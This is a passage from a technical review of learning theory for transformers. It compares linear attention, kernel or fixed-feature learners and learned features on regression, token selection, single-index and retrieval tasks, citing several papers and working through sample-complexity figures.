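where Λ_i is the curvature of the loss in that direction and b_i measures how strongly the data pushes along it. Directions with high curvature settle first.

With d = 10 and n = 100, training on 10 sequences brought the training error almost to zero while the test error rose. With 100 training sequences, the test error fell steadily. Bai and Huang call the first outcome memorisation, but every sequence in their data has its own task, so the model is overfitting particular sequences, unlike the memorising predictor, which recognises stored tasks. In a simpler version with d² weights and no weight decay, the change between the two outcomes comes after the number of sequences passes d². With fewer sequences, the training loss has no curvature in some directions.

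The solution is exact because training only reweights a fixed list of products. By the usual definition, linear attention is therefore a fixed-feature learner, even though training W also changes what attention responds to. Both descriptions fit this model, and part of the disagreement about feature learning is over which one to use.

Linear attention supplies very good features before training, because it sums y_i x_i over the context and leaves about d² products to weight. Turnbull and Simon estimate that a general kernel needs about n²d²/2 training sequences to reach degree three. For d = 8 and n = 16, that is about 8,200 sequences, while linear attention has 64 products to weight.

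However, linear attention can only learn linear rules. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when answers depend on a nonlinear function of one direction in the input, linear attention extracts the linear part and the rest acts as noise. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that no stack of linear attention layers, however deep, beats a linear least-squares predictor on nonlinear targets, and that feed-forward layers can supply the missing nonlinear features.

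### Selecting the right token

The results on the other side prove that attention can do something that another kind of model can't do, or can't do efficiently. Two of them concern selection, which is closer to retrieval than regression is. In *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024), the model receives n random tokens with d components each, followed by a list of s positions, and must output the average of the tokens at those positions.

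They prove that gradient descent on the population loss trains a one-layer softmax transformer to do this, with a width proportional to d + s log n. A fully connected network needs on the order of nd units or more in its first layer, however deep it is. Ignoring constants, for n = 1,000, d = 10 and s = 2, the transformer's width is about 24, while the fully connected network needs at least 10,000 first-layer units.

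This result concerns width. The proof uses the population loss, so it does not show how many training sequences either model needs. The lower bound also holds for fully connected networks that learn their features, so it shows an advantage of the attention architecture and does not separate learned features from fixed ones. A fixed-feature learner could solve the task exactly if its features included the products of every token component with every position's entry in the list. There are n²d of these products, or 10 million in the example, and without further assumptions, finding a weight for each would take a comparable number of sequences.

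*Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) studies a task that requires the model to find the relevant token by its content. One token, at a random position, is shifted in a hidden direction k*. The answer is that token's component along a second hidden direction v*, plus noise. The best linear predictor has to give every position a small weight. In the paper's setting where shifted and unshifted tokens have the same typical length, this predictor explains about 5% of the variance that a perfect predictor could explain when there are 10 tokens. With 100 tokens it explains about 0.5%, hardly better than always answering zero.

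A simplified attention layer that knows k* and v* reaches the lowest possible error as d grows, provided n is much smaller than d. From almost all starting points in a restricted set, gradient descent on the population loss finds both directions, up to a shared sign that does not affect the output. In experiments, it also found them from random starting points if the sharpness of attention decreased during training. It learned v* much sooner than k*, so it again learned what to read out before where to look.

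Marion and colleagues compare the attention layer with linear predictors, but nonlinear fixed features do far better than those. One example is the sum over tokens of (X_j · k*)(X_j · v*), divided by the size of the shift, which is a degree-two polynomial in the input. A short calculation gives it an error of about 2n/d. For d = 400 and n = 10 this is roughly 0.05, compared with 0.5 for always answering zero and 0.47 for the best linear predictor. A kernel learner can therefore represent a good solution when n is much smaller than d. But it has to find the right combination of 1.6 million products of two components of the same token, whereas the attention layer learns two vectors of 400 numbers. Neither the number of products nor the number of parameters is a proved number of training sequences, because Marion and colleagues analyse the population loss.

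### Finding a feature inside the prompt

The direct comparisons of how many examples different methods need concern single-index tasks, in which the answer is σ(β · x) for some nonlinear function σ and a direction β that changes from prompt to prompt. The model must work out β from the examples in the prompt. *Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning* (Nishikawa, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer pretrained by a gradient-based method does this, and that it needs fewer examples than any method with a fixed set of features, including kernel methods.

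It also needs fewer examples than a known lower bound for methods that learn only from averages of the answer times some function of the item. This is possible because the softmax applies a nonlinear function to the answers. For example, if σ(z) = z³ − 3z, the answer is uncorrelated with every product of fewer than three item components, but its square is correlated with products of two. There are far fewer products of two to estimate than products of three.

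*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares a kernel learner and a feature learner on the same tasks. Both use one linear attention layer. The kernel learner applies a fixed nonlinear map to every item before attention. The feature learner applies attention to the raw items, which reduces the prompt to one number, and then learns a nonlinear function of that number. The paper proves that the kernel learner needs about d^k examples in the context to use the degree-k part of σ, while the feature learner needs only about d examples to use all the parts. This assumes that σ has a linear part.

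In their experiments, a linear part of σ contributes 75% of the answer's variance and a quadratic part contributes 25%. For this σ, their formulas give the following errors when d is very large and pretraining data is unlimited. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.

| Examples in the context | Kernel learner | Feature learner |
|---|---|---|
| 4d | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 16d | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 64d | 0.27 | 0.03 |

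The kernel learner can't get below 0.25 until the context has about d² examples.

The two learners also need different amounts of pretraining data. With d = 32, the kernel learner has 559 features per item and needs many more than 559², or about 312,000, training sequences to settle. The feature learner needs many more than 32², or about 1,000. Gu and colleagues also tested both after pretraining on 24 tasks with 1,024 examples per context. After 36,864 sequences, the feature learner had the lower error on new tasks (0.42 against 0.68). After 1.2 million, it still had the lower error on new tasks (0.35 against 0.66), but the kernel learner had become slightly better on the 24 training tasks (0.037 against 0.046). The kernel learner can also do better when the test contexts differ greatly in length from the training contexts, because the feature learner's final function is tuned to one length.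 The predictions behind these experiments use the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but simulations match them closely.

A transformer can also learn a feature that all tasks share during pretraining. If every β lies in the same r-dimensional subspace, the prompt length a pretrained transformer needs depends on r and not on d, according to *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context* (2024). Any method that uses only the prompt needs at least about d examples.

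These theorems do not contradict Turnbull and Simon, because "fixed features" refers to a different learner in each case. In single-index tasks, it describes the procedure that the trained model applies to its context, while in Turnbull and Simon's argument it describes the learner that training adjusts. A kernel learner with enough data could approximate a high-degree function of the whole prompt that extracts β. It would then learn a feature in context without having learned any in training, though these papers give no evidence that this would be practical.

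### What exact matching would cost

Turnbull and Simon show that a fixed-feature learner can generalise to new tasks in regression with normally distributed items. They leave open whether this holds for other in-context tasks, and they acknowledge that feature learning is more efficient. Linear attention, linear predictors and narrow fully connected networks have limits that come from the form of the model, so no training method would remove them. The comparisons between kernels and learned features are about efficiency rather than what is possible.

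Retrieval, unlike regression, requires matching sharp enough to pick one item out of many. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, with 100 pairs and random items of 63 components, the degree-three sum Σ_i y_i (x_i · x_q) gives the right sign only about 79% of the time, because the 99 wrong items add noise. Squaring the dot products raises this to over 99.9% and makes the sum degree five. A fixed-feature learner can also represent the degree-five sum, but if Turnbull and Simon's estimate carries over, a general kernel would need about 20 million sequences just to reach degree three, and far more to reach degree five. A softmax attention layer needs only a larger match strength β to match more sharply.

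Whether a model can retrieve with fixed features depends on which features are fixed. A layer can retrieve without trained attention if its key-query matrix is frozen at a large multiple of the identity, but not if it is frozen at a random matrix W, because the score x_iᵀ W x_q is then as likely to be high for a wrong item as for the match. Turnbull and Simon's random-feature networks do not test frozen attention, since they have no attention and instead freeze a layer that reads the whole context.

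The closest evidence is Han and Ghoshdastidar's experiment on in-context bigrams, in which training only the output weights, with attention frozen at its random starting values, did far worse than training both. Enough random heads could still combine into a matching head. With linear attention and outputs that only reweight the heads, reproducing the identity matrix exactly takes about d² random heads, or nearly 4,000 for d = 63 components, to replace one trained head. In Han and Ghoshdastidar's theorem on finding a fixed symbol, one trained head likewise replaces many frozen ones.
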